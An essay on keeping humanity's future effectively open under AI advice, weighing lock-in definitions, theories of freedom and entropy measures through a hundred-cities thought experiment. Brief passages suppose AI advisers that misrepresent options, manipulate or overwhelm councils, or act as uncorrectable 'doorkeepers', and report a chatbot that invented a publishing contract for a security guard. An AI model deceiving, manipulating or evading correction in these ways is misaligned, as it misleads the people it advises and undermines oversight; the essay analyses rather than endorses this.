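# Formally open versus effectively predetermined futures under AI advice

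## What does it mean to keep the future open?

Option preservation is the policy of acting now so that people can still choose among many different futures later. Many proposals for handling the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain) include it, because the decisions people make then may set the course of civilisation for a very long time.

The case for keeping the future open starts from our ignorance of what a perfect society looks like. Every generation has had members who felt sure they knew, and their descendants found the errors obvious. The present generation is probably no exception, so anyone who builds a lasting order around today's best guesses will probably build today's mistakes into it. The policy therefore leaves the largest choices to future deciders, in the hope that they will be wiser. Future deciders are the people, or other agents,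 who will later choose among the options that the present generation keeps for them.

People can be wrong about what values are, as well as about which values to hold. Moral realists think there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny this. The reason for waiting applies on either view. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) points out that where a realist talks about the correct moral view, an anti-realist can talk about the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. In both cases, present opinion may fall short of what matters, and later opinion may come closer. The argument fails only for someone who is sure that their present preferences are the ones that count, however much reflection might change them.

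### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill treats preserving options as part of a larger aim. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), he defines a viatopia as a stage that society passes through while "on track for a near-best future", whichever future that proves to be. He thinks people can often recognise a good intermediate stage without knowing the destination. For example, a teenager with no career in mind still does well to get an education, and travellers lost in the wild do well to climb to where they can see.

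He contrasts this with two rival approaches. Utopians pick an ideal end state and aim for it, which has a bad track record. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem and then the next. He thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once and force choices such as whether to speed AI up for the sake of cures or slow it down for the sake of wisdom.

MacAskill offers a provisional list of what a viatopia might contain. Any society would want some of these things, whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The other items concern how a society chooses its direction. The first is "preserving optionality", which he describes as keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The others are people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, deliberation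 in which better arguments win over time, decision procedures that help people get what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this.

In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of the same essay, MacAskill (2026) defines a viatopia more strictly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. This definition doesn't depend on the number of options, so a society with one nearly certain path ahead would qualify if the path were good enough. Open options are therefore on the list as a means to a good outcome, and by that standard an option that almost certainly nobody will take adds almost nothing.

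Viatopia generalises the long reflection, an older idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted. In the long reflection, the world is stable and safe from calamity while people debate what a good life is and work out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one proposal for what a viatopia could look like. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) recalls that MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years in 2018, but by 2026 thought the process might not take very long in calendar time, given how much thinking superintelligence could do.

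In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a one-month pause in frontier AI development could be enough to begin with, since decision-makers could extend it if they needed more time. How long the whole process takes would depend partly on whether people insist on reflecting for themselves or defer to AI advisers. Torges expects deference on matters of fact to become normal quickly, because the systems will keep being right and selection will favour people who defer fast. Changing values is slower, in Torges's view, because people don't acquire new values just by hearing where reflection would have led.

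Wei Dai objected in a reply to MacAskill's forum post that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that the vast majority seem to lack the raw capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI seems likely to make this worse, or at least not improve it enough. David Mathers asked why anyone should be better at describing a viatopia than at describing a utopia. Optionality seems to be the item least vulnerable to Mathers's question, since nobody needs to know which future is best to avoid closing off the others. But people would still need to know what counts as closing off a future.

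### A hundred cities

The obvious way to close off an option is to remove or forbid it, and most concrete proposals guard against that. To keep options open, MacAskill recommends preventing autocracy, delaying the grab for resources in space, and putting expiry dates on major laws so that they lapse unless later people renew them. (Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years.) He also recommends slowing the growth of AI capabilities, which is partly a different kind of measure because it buys time to think.

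These measures mostly keep options formally open, meaning that nothing would prevent the deciders from taking them if they tried. But a choice can be effectively predetermined, with its outcome nearly certain in advance, even when every option is formally open.

Imagine a hundred self-governing cities. Once a decade, each city chooses among eight ways of raising and schooling its children. One keeps children at home until they are seven, another puts them in mixed-age groups that largely teach themselves, and another apprentices them early to working adults. No city ever bans any of the eight. The teachers, buildings and money for each are available, and a city that votes for a change gets it. Before voting, every city consults AI advisers, which are all much alike. Decade after decade, almost all the cities choose the same way, and anyone who knew the advisers could have predicted which.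 Each choice also influences later votes to some degree, because the children it shapes become voters within a few decades.

On paper, the hundred cities are close to an arrangement that philosophers have recommended. Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue different visions and anyone may leave. MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* made a similar case for a "morally exploratory world", which Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* summarises as keeping humanity's options open as much as possible. In MacAskill's version, the best societies are supposed to win out over time because people freely choose them. The hundred cities have the freedom this requires, but they hardly differ from one another.

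The assumption about advisers is plausible. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, MacAskill expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, often without strong views about the answer, while a handful of companies determine how those systems are disposed to advise. This is a forecast, and how similar the advice is and how far people follow it are empirical questions.

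Ji (2026) raises a related worry in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt when they confront a transformative and often irreversible choice as their own, aware of the life not taken, and drift when they enter a future through inertia, circumstance or the momentum of a procedure. Ji argues that AI guidance can move people towards drifting while leaving the outward marks of opting in place, even when they have abundant options. That fits the version of the cities in which the councils vote because the ranked list had an obvious top entry, but not the version in which every council argues for months, understands all eight ways, and still votes predictably. Ji is concerned with weakened agency, which the cities could have without predictability, and vice versa.

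### Two definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future call the failure of option preservation "lock-in", and they use the word in two senses.

In one sense, a society is locked in when it cannot leave its present state, or can do so only with great difficulty. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "lock-in" for choices that are difficult to reverse once established. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which models people and AI systems that learn from one another, defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

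In the other sense, a society is locked in when it very probably will not leave its current state. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, includes a simple one in which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill rejects the "cannot leave" definition because it misses some of the central cases he thinks the word should cover. For example, powerful people might shape a society in a certain way and go on shaping it that way indefinitely. They could change their views and then change the society, but they won't. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes a dictatorship whose subjects endorse it because somebody designed them to, so a ruler who knows that nobody will ever rebel doesn't need surveillance.

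Plain persistence does not satisfy him either. A society might swing between boom and bust for ever, stuck in a narrow range of trajectories although no single state lasts. Or one event might settle how things eventually turn out while a great deal goes on changing in the meantime. He therefore adopts the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). On their account a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

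- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind the probabilities that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one. This observer would still treat effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random.

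They have their own reason for avoiding Ord's wording. To say that a change is almost impossible, one must first say who has which options. That is hard to settle for beings created to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether a mind built never to want something has the option of choosing it. Using a probability avoids this question. They acknowledge one of the drawbacks, which is that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind, but probably won't. It is a further question whether the thoughtful kind of convergence is a loss at all. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree.

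On the "cannot leave" definition, the hundred cities are not locked in, because any city could adopt another way at its next vote and would succeed. On the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, they are locked in, given two assumptions. The first is that, before the advisers arrived, the informed observer would have given several of the eight ways a fair chance of prevailing. The second is that the observer's forecast reaches far ahead. If the observer thinks a later generation of advisers may well favour something else, the current pattern may be temporary, and the cities are not locked in.

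Which feature is being forecast also matters. Suppose each of the 100 cities had a 2% chance of breaking away in a given decade, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, while the chance that most do is close to zero. The general pattern can therefore be locked in even though at least one city breaks away in most decades. Independence is unrealistic, though, because cities with similar advisers would tend to move together if the advice changed. How long the pattern lasts therefore depends largely on how long the advice stays the same.

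Soft lock-in is a lasting narrowing of what people will choose that happens without any option being removed or forbidden. Much of *AGI and Lock-in* concerns a different case, in which a dominant institution uses AI systems to enforce a fixed set of values for millions of years. Soft lock-in doesn't need an enforcer and may not need a planner. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausible that the world's values would stabilise by default under certain conditions, including human immortality and an end to new technology. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill likewise allows that bad forms of lock-in could come about gradually, without anyone starting from a grand long-term plan.

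Three processes could bring the cities to this point. Convergent advice occurs when AI systems that are the same or alike give many people similar recommendations, as when all hundred councils hear the same case for the same school. A default is what happens if a person makes no active choice, so a city that never votes might keep last decade's way. Cultural drift is gradual change in shared values, habits and ideas that nobody chose as a whole, and it could go on until nobody takes seven of the eight ways seriously anymore.

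### Predictable and causally determined

A choice is effectively predetermined if a well-informed observer could predict it with near certainty. This is a weaker claim than causal determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Philosophers have long disputed whether free will is compatible with determinism, but the example of the hundred cities does not depend on the answer. In a hundred other cities, the votes might scatter over all eight outcomes, so that nobody could predict the results. The two groups differ in how much an observer could know in advance, and determinism cannot explain that difference because it is either true of both groups or false of both.

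A confident prediction does not show that a person lacks freedom. A woman's friends can be practically certain that she will not swap her dog for a bus ticket. They are certain because they know what she cares about, and their certainty does not make her less free.

Torges observes that when someone hears a forecast of their own choice, the forecast becomes one of the inputs to that choice, so it can be accurate only if it stays true after they have heard it. Suppose forecasters tell the cities a year ahead which way they will choose. The councils may vote as forecast because they would have done so anyway, in which case the announcement made no difference. They may vote that way because the announcement made the matter look settled, in which case the forecast has, as Torges puts it, decided in their stead. Or enough of them may vote the other way out of annoyance, in which case the announced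 forecast was wrong and the outcome was never as certain as it looked.

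## If nobody will take an option, has it been lost?

In the hundred cities, any council can still adopt one of the seven neglected ways of schooling children by voting for it. Whether the cities have lost anything depends partly on what it takes to have an option. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question about freedom, and most of them wrote long before anyone could consult an AI adviser.

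### Counting doors

The simplest answer comes from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) describes a free man as one who is not hindered from doing what he has the will, strength and wit to do. On this view, an obstacle limits a person's freedom only if it blocks something the person wants to do. Hobbes defended this position in a long quarrel with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop. In one of their examples, a man is still deciding whether to play tennis while the door of the court is shut. Hobbes held that the door does not impede the man until he has a will to play.

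Hobbes's view is more sensible than it may sound, since everyone lacks some options and nobody pities a person for lacking the ones she would never take. On his view, people in the cities have lost nothing, because they want one kind of school and they get it. Someone who agrees with him can still support option preservation, because wants may change later. But an option is then worth keeping only in proportion to the chance that somebody will come to want it, and in the cities that chance is close to zero. A follower of Hobbes would see little harm in closing the seven unused kinds of school and spending the money on something else.

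In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea that a person is free if nothing stands in the way of what she wants. On that definition, a prisoner who wants to leave her cell is unfree, which is the right result, but she could become free either by getting the door open or by ceasing to want to leave. Berlin thought it absurd to count her as free in the second case, since she is still locked in. He added that a tyrant or a "hidden persuader" (a phrase of the time for advertisers) could, on this definition, liberate people by conditioning them to want only the life he had designed for them.

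Berlin made the same mistake in the first version of his lecture and corrected it when he reissued the text in 1969. He now defined freedom as the absence of obstacles to possible choices, including choices a person has no wish to make. On this view, a man who could walk through many open doors is just as free if he prefers to sit still.

That remark more or less settles the verdict on the cities. All eight doors are open, so each city is as free as it could be in this respect, even if an observer could easily predict which door it will use. Berlin's insistence that unwanted options count doesn't support people who worry about the cities, because the cities still have those options.

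Berlin's argument, however, shows only that changing the prisoner's wish doesn't unlock his door. The tyrant likewise closes off other lives as well as making people content without them. If a persuader changed everyone's wishes but left every door open, the number of open doors would stay the same. Counting doors therefore couldn't establish whether AI advisers are persuaders of this kind.

Berlin did not think that counting a person's options was enough to measure their freedom. In a footnote to the lecture, he lists other factors, including how easy each option is to realize, how important it is in the person's plan of life, how far deliberate human acts open or close it, and how much the surrounding society values it. If society's valuation matters, an option that everyone has stopped valuing adds less freedom than one that people still value. Berlin gives no way to work out how much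 less, and he thought any such estimate would be impressionistic.

We can also concede something to Hobbes without letting people's actual wishes decide everything. Nicolas Côté's *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021) recounts two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. A person with several interesting lives open to her gains no freedom from the extra option of being beheaded at dawn. A car buyer gains none from being offered a car identical to another in the showroom except for a defective gearbox. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu therefore proposed that an added option should count only if at least some rational person could prefer it to the others. The seven neglected ways pass this test easily. Plenty of reasonable parents could prefer mixed-age groups, even if hardly any current parents do.

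Berlin's concept of positive liberty comes closer to the worry about the cities than his concept of negative liberty. Negative liberty depends on which options other people leave open, while positive liberty means being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a driver whom nobody stops, but who is driving because of a craving she would rather be rid of. She has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. The same may be true of the cities if they follow their advisers out of a habit they dislike and cannot break.

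Berlin distrusted appeals to positive liberty because rulers had often used them to coerce people in the name of the selves they ought to have been. Similarly, an authority that thought the cities were not really governing themselves might take away their votes and assign twelve or thirteen cities to each way of schooling to create variety.

### The doorkeeper

Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, accepts Berlin's argument but thinks it supports a stronger conclusion than Berlin drew. If a prisoner can't become free by adjusting her wishes to a locked door, she can't become free by flattering the guard into unlocking it either, because she would still need his permission to come and go. Hobbes requires only that the door a person pushes be open, and Berlin requires that all the doors be open. Pettit also requires that there be no doorkeeper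 who can close them at will. He calls this freedom as non-domination. The standard example is a slave who is unfree even if her kindly master never interferes.

Pettit is also specific about what counts as interference. When a person is choosing between A and B, somebody else can interfere in four ways:

- by removing B;
- by replacing B with something worse, as a robber does when he makes keeping one's wallet cost a bullet;
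- by misrepresenting B, so that she decides on false information;
- by manipulating her capacity to choose, for example through hypnosis.

Sincere advice is none of these, as long as she may refuse it. The adviser gives reasons, and she decides what to do about them. On this account, it doesn't matter how often she agrees.

An AI adviser could interfere with a city in any of the four ways. It might refuse to draw up plans for apprenticeships, which would come close to removing the option if the city could no longer plan anything without AI. The company behind it might charge a punishing fee for those plans. The adviser might overstate what apprenticeships cost. Or it might give the council so many thousands of pages that the exhausted councillors accept whichever option is listed first. On Pettit's account, an adviser that does none of this, and honestly tells each council which school it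 thinks is best and why, interferes with nobody, even if a hundred councils hear the same advice and all take it.

The company that controls the adviser may still be a doorkeeper. Suppose it could secretly change what every adviser recommends overnight, without answering to anybody, but for now chooses to keep the advisers honest. The councils then get honest advice only because the company allows it, so the company dominates them. If the cities can instead inspect the advisers, switch to others and take the company to court, the domination is gone or much reduced, although the votes may be the same as before. Pettit would therefore object to some cities with predictable votes and not to others. He would want to fix the company's unchecked power, but would have no reason to fix the sameness of the votes. An AI system that pursued its own aims, and that nobody could correct, would presumably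 be a doorkeeper too.

Critics object that Pettit counts too many people as doorkeepers. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who has secretly kept control of a nuclear missile. The general makes everyone less secure, but it seems odd to say that everyone is less free. In "Freedom from Fear" (2007), Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson object to Pettit's focus on whether interference is possible, because it always is, since any passer-by could attack. They defend a view they call probabilism, on which a person is less free the more likely others are to interfere with her. On this view, if there were one chance in a thousand that the company would ever tamper with the advisers, the cities would be almost as free as they would be without it. If the chance were one in three, they would be a good deal less free.

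The probabilities in probabilism measure how likely others are to interfere with a choice, not how likely the person is to make it. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a city will vote for the usual school, and no chance that anyone would obstruct it if it voted for another. By Goodin and Jackson's standard, the city is fully free to vote for another.

Pettit can answer them with the case of the guard. Flattery makes the guard less likely to lock the door, so if a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, the prisoner could make herself free by flattery. This reply seems right when the probability is low because of the guard's mood. It has less force when the probability is low because of courts, competitors or incapacity, but Pettit wants those kinds of checks anyway, so the two sides may differ less in practice than in theory.

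Goldwater defends the older view that freedom is non-interference, and argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve some interference. On that view, the company's hold over the advisers should involve some interference with the cities, such as an implied threat that makes councillors careful. A company that has never used its power or told anyone about it would be a hard case for this view.

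All these writers look for somebody who obstructs the chooser or could do so. If the advisers are honest and accountable, the hundred cities may have no such person.

### Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina

Côté asks how likely people are to do what they set out to do, whoever or whatever gets in the way. In one example, two students called Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina can spend each night of a week filling in job applications, solving logic problems, working on their essays or going out drinking with friends. Both would love to go out, but they have deadlines that they think matter more, so they have resolved to stay in. Regina nearly always keeps her resolution, while Willy nearly always ends up at the pub.

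The usual measures of freedom treat an option as either available to a person or not, so by these measures Willy and Regina are equally free. Côté thinks this is a mistake because it ignores accessibility, the probability that someone who intends to take an option will succeed in taking it. If Willy would manage to work on one in five of the nights he meant to, working has an accessibility of 0.2 for him, while for Regina it might be 0.95. Accessibility is one way to make Berlin's remark precise that freedom depends on how easy each possibility is to realize.

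Oddly, this means Willy might be freer if his friends left town. He would have one fewer option, but the three that remained would become much more accessible to him. A person's surroundings also affect how accessible an option is. Côté describes two people who have completed treatment for cocaine addiction, with the same strength of will and the same options. Perseus goes back to his old flat, where reminders of the drug set off his cravings. Cassandra moves to a part of town without such reminders, although a dealer is a short drive away. Staying clean is more accessible to her than to him. By the same reasoning, an adviser that constantly brought up one school could make the other seven less accessible while leaving all of them available, at least in cities that were trying to resist it.

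The obvious objection is that a weak will is Willy's own problem, and that only other people can make him unfree. Côté replies that other people often exploit weak wills, as when someone waves a bag of cocaine under an addict's nose. A large corporation might use propaganda to create addiction-like desires and then trigger them whenever it suited the business. The line between inner and outer obstacles also isn't very clear. If someone falls into a pit and can't get out, one could blame the depth of the pit or the weakness of her jump.

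Working takes Willy more effort than it takes Regina. Another objection is that this simply makes his options worse than hers, but it need not, because some people value struggle. Willy might be a keen reader of Nietzsche who despises Regina's easy life, and he would still be more likely than she is to fail.

*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on the journal article in which Côté first set out these cases, points out that accessibility depends on the person as well as the option, since the same evening's work is more accessible to Regina than to Willy. It also extends the idea from willpower to money. Two people may have all the same options within reach, but the poorer one has to work longer and harder for them. Two cities with the same eight ways on paper could also differ in how hard those ways are to take.

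However, none of this makes the hundred cities less free. A city that votes for a change gets it, so all eight ways have an accessibility close to 1. Côté's measure covers how likely people are to do something if they intend to, but not how likely they are to form the intention. Suppose a man resolves every evening to practise the piano but does so only one evening in a hundred, while his neighbour wants to practise one evening in a hundred and always does. They practise equally often, but practising has an accessibility of 0.01 for the man and 1 for his neighbour. The cities are like the neighbour because they are unlikely to vote for a change but would get it if they did.

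### What people cannot bring themselves to do

A city might fail to adopt apprenticeships because it cannot, for example if no employer will take children on. It might lack the will, for example if its council decides every decade to switch and loses its nerve each time. Or it might not want to.

Côté describes a woman with severe depression who sometimes can't bring herself to act. She can usually force herself to go to work and see her friends, but on some mornings her will fails and she can't get out of bed, although she thinks getting up would be best for her. Côté doubts that she is weak-willed, since no strong desire is pulling her the other way. Still, she would rightly regard the end of her depression as a liberation, even if it gave her no new options, because she could count on herself again.

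The depressed woman and the nervous council form an intention and then fail, so accessibility captures what is wrong. It works less well when the inability stops the intention from forming. In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man looking at a bowl of small red sweets. The man has a morbid aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. On a plain reading of Côté's definition, the sweets are fully accessible to him, which seems wrong.

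Côté could reply that even if the man formed the intention, his aversion would probably still stop him from acting on it, so the accessibility is low. That may be a good enough answer for the sweets, but it is harder to apply to a council that cannot take apprenticeships seriously enough to propose them. Nobody knows what it would take for such a council to form the intention, or how else it would have to differ. From outside, it is also hard to tell this council from one that has considered apprenticeships and doesn't want them. Accessibility is therefore a useful measure of one kind of loss, but a high figure doesn't rule out other kinds.

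Harry Frankfurt questioned whether such an inability has to be a loss. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and she decides to do it. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't go through with it, though she has found no flaw in her reasoning. Frankfurt calls giving the child away "unthinkable" for her. Unlike an addict who hates a craving he can't resist, the mother has no wish to overcome what stops her, because it comes from what she most cares about. In "Rationality and the Unthinkable" (1988), Frankfurt goes further and argues that having too many choices can leave people disoriented about what they want and who they are.

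On Côté's measure, the mother looks much like Willy, since both intend to do something and fail. Côté could accept this, because the measure deliberately leaves values out. He says a workaholic's compulsion makes him less free to take a holiday, whether or not the work is worth doing. So neither a low nor a high figure for accessibility shows whether something has gone wrong.

Suppose people in the cities can't bring themselves to apprentice young children because they regard it as child labour. Their inability expresses their values, and removing it to keep the future open would be an odd way to help them. This seems to be the best reply to the view that a narrower choice must be a worse one.

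The reply depends on whose values they are, though. Frankfurt held that a person's responsibility does not depend on how she came to have the desires she stands behind. If ownership of values works the same way, a city whose advisers spent thirty years cultivating a horror of child labour owns that value as fully as one whose horror grew out of its own bad experience. Berlin's hidden persuader would then have done nothing wrong, provided the persuasion was thorough. Pettit could distinguish the two cities if the advisers had manipulated people, but not if they had merely been sincere and convincing.

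### The outward signs of choice

In *The Illusion of Opting*, Ji focuses on how a choice came about. People can drift into a future, or they can undergo what Edna Ullmann-Margalit called conversion, in which a new way of valuing things overtakes their agency. Ji thinks AI can cause conversion when a system shapes a future for people and they adopt it before they have had room to test or contest it. This objection does not depend on how things turn out, since a life that someone drifted into may be satisfying and one that she confronted and chose may be painful.

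According to Ji, AI advice weakens a "meta-capacity", the ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures, which people acquire with help from families, institutions, role models and chances to experiment. Ji's explanation is that some choices change the person who makes them, so she can't fully judge the result in advance. A system can estimate her chance of getting into a course or finding a job afterwards, but no estimate can settle what living that life will mean to her. When the system gives her a score or a ranking anyway, a deep uncertainty starts to look like an ordinary one, and she may stop asking the questions that would have prepared her to choose.

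Ji's two main cases do not support this equally well. One is about a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him to go to a meeting to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Pettit's category of misrepresentation describes most of what went wrong, and the guard had no real contract to accept or refuse.

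The other case is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler work that junior programmers used to do. Nobody has deceived her or blocked her from another degree. Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit would not object, and neither would Côté, since the student can do what she intends. If the student has lost something, only Ji's account identifies it.

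But it is not clear that she has lost any ability to choose. She may just have made a reasonable bet in a changing labour market, as students did before AI. Ji accepts that teachers, families and markets have always shaped what people aspire to, but argues that AI poses a distinctive danger because it compresses these slow, revisable influences into a single quick pathway that the person takes for her own idea. Ji supports this causal claim with argument and illustration, but does not compare students guided by AI with students guided by persuasive relatives. Ji does propose that evaluators check whether a system widens or narrows users' ability to deliberate about ends, compare alternatives and change course, which is roughly the evidence the claim needs.

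Ji's view also conflicts with Frankfurt's when someone wholeheartedly endorses a life she drifted into. Frankfurt's view implies that the life is hers, whereas Ji's implies that something was missing from the way she entered it. Ji's view of the thirty-year persuasion is more natural, but it is open to Berlin's worry about who gets to tell a contented person that she never really chose.

Ji proposes three fairly gentle imperatives as remedies. "Existential honesty" requires AI systems to mark the limits of what they can know, the values they assume and the alternatives they make less visible. "Ecological rationality" requires guidance to fit people's circumstances, because a recommendation that is one input among many for a well-supported person may be all that somebody with few trusted guides and little room for error has to go on. "Counterfactual reparation" requires institutions to record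 the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit the decision, and help them return to paths that the advice displaced.

In the hundred cities, an honest adviser would admit that it can't know what each kind of childhood will mean to the people who have lived it. It would also take account of a poor city's smaller margin for error. A city that regretted its choice would get help retraining its teachers, which would do more than the other measures to keep the neglected ways accessible. None of this forces a council to differ from its neighbours, so Berlin would have less to fear from it than from a quota.

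## How can we measure whether a future is effectively open?

Suppose the voting records of the hundred cities show that, in the last decade before the AI advisers arrived, 30 cities chose the most popular way of schooling, 20 chose the next, and 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 chose the other six. A few decades later, 93 cities choose the same way, and one city chooses each of the other seven. The cities' choices have clearly narrowed. Economists and philosophers have proposed at least four numbers that might describe this narrowing, mostly as measures of freedom, but two of the four stay the same.

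### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by how much freedom of choice they offer. They started from three assumptions that seem hard to reject:

- a menu with only one option offers no freedom of choice, so all such menus are equal;
- two options offer more freedom than one;
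- if two people gain the same new option, whichever of them was freer before is still freer.

Together, these assumptions imply that menus can only be ranked by counting their options. With four options a, b, c and d, the first assumption means that {a} and {c} rank equally. By the third assumption, they still rank equally when b is added to both, so {a, b} ranks equally with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} and {d} rank equally, and adding c to both makes {b, c} rank equally with {c, d}. So {a, b} ranks equally with {c, d}, and the same steps work for any two pairs and then for larger menus. Since {a, b} ranks above {a}, adding c to both shows that three options rank above two. Pattanaik and Xu called the resulting rule naive, and Côté notes that they present it as a kind of impossibility result, because plausible assumptions lead to a rule that hardly anyone wants.

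The third assumption is the main problem, because it ignores how similar the new option is to the old ones. Adding a ninth way of schooling that differed from apprenticeship only in the colour of the apprentices' overalls would raise the count to 9. In any case, the cities' count stays at 8 after the advisers arrive.

Côté (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, replaces the count with a sum of accessibilities, each being the chance of success for someone who intends to take that option:

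F = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

If every accessibility is either 0 or 1, this is the ordinary count of options. Otherwise it can distinguish between people who have the same options, such as Willy and Regina. It also works when a yes or no answer about whether someone has an option seems wrong. Suppose a woman wakes up in a room locked with a combination she doesn't know. Leaving is an option for her, but its accessibility may be one in a thousand, and it rises as she rules out combinations.

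Simply adding up the options' chances of success can rank a single option above several, though. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* derives this rule from generalised versions of Pattanaik and Xu's assumptions, but needs a further assumption that only the total matters, not how it is distributed over the options. One option that is certain to succeed (a total of 1) therefore scores higher than five options that each succeed one time in ten (a total of 0.5). This is odd, because a person with a single option has nothing to choose between.

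The philosopher Ian Carter would drop the condition about intention and use the expected number of options, based on the plain probability that other people prevent each one. Côté defends the condition with the case of a mind-reading enemy, who blocks whatever a person sets out to do and otherwise leaves her alone. Hardly anything is blocked at any moment, so Carter's number is high, but Côté's is close to zero because the person fails at nearly everything she tries. Similarly, an education ministry that obstructed only the cities that tried to depart from the usual approach would have almost no record of obstruction if hardly any city tried.

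The hundred cities have no such ministry, so their total accessibility is about 8 in both periods.

### Entropy

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, looked at what people actually choose. Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, had taken the other approach in 1987, when he published axioms for freedom of decision. One of them said that a larger set of choices always gives more freedom. As he acknowledges, critics replied that a larger set doesn't mean much if the choices are only formally available and nothing shows that they are genuine possibilities for the chooser. This objection is close to the worry about the cities.

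His new measure was entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of choices that go to option i, and an option that nobody chooses contributes nothing. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Two equally popular options give 1 bit, four give 2, and eight give 3, the maximum for eight options. If everyone chooses the same option, the entropy is zero.

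Before the advisers arrived, the way used by 30% of the cities contributed 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3), or 0.52 bits. The others contributed 0.46, 0.41, 0.33, 0.33, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22, for a total of about 2.71 bits. Afterwards, the dominant way contributes only 0.10 bits and the other seven contribute about 0.07 each, for a total of about 0.56. The entropy H is easier to grasp as an effective number of options, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally popular options that would have the same entropy. The cities had about 6.5 effective options before and have about 1.5 now.

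The seven dissenting cities account for more than four-fifths of the remaining 0.56 bits. If one of them joined the majority, the total would fall to 0.48, so the figure depends heavily on what a few cities do.

Suppes applied the measure to American presidential elections. By popular vote, the freest were those of 1860, when Abraham Lincoln beat three rivals with about 40% of the vote, and 1912, when Woodrow Wilson beat Theodore Roosevelt, William Taft and several others. Both have an entropy of 1.87 bits. The least free, at 0.98 bits, was that of 1964, when Lyndon Johnson beat Barry Goldwater. Counting candidates would put 1964 above 1860, because Suppes lists five for 1964 and four for 1860, but three of the five had only about 100,000 votes between them, out of 70 million. The effective number of candidates was about 3.7 in 1860 and 2.0 in 1964.

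The 1860 election is an awkward model of freedom. Women and enslaved people could not vote, and voters in much of the South had no ballot for Lincoln, so some of the national spread in votes arose because regions had different candidates on the ballot. Southern states began to secede within weeks of the election. Suppes saw freedom as one value among several, and he did not think more entropy is always better. Entropy is highest when a huge number of candidates get equally tiny shares of the vote, and he thought such a country might be very hard to govern.

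Suppes also discusses an objection that applies directly to the cities. Suppose a candidate wins by 90% to 10%, which gives only 0.47 bits, after a serious campaign in which everyone could speak freely. It seems wrong to say that the voters lost freedom by agreeing with one another. Suppes grants that the objection has some merit. One could instead try to measure real dissent before the vote, the pressure people were under and each candidate's resources. But he notes that such data are hard to get, whereas election results are excellent data, and he expects the two approaches to agree in most cases. He would be surprised if a very free process produced a very lopsided result, and he is suspicious of any politics in which everyone may speak and campaign but doing so has almost no effect.

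For ordinary politics this is probably a decent rule of thumb, since an opposition with money, time and a free press usually wins a fair number of votes. But Suppes gives no evidence of how often the rule holds, and the objection still stands in principle, because 90% of voters may have seen that one candidate was better. Low entropy is therefore a reason to investigate how people came to agree, but it can't explain their agreement. Suppes compares it to the speed of a moving body, which doesn't show what forces set the body moving. The cities would score 0.56 bits whether their councils were persuaded, tired or frightened. Entropy also doesn't measure responsiveness, which is how much more likely the councils would be to choose another option if it were better.

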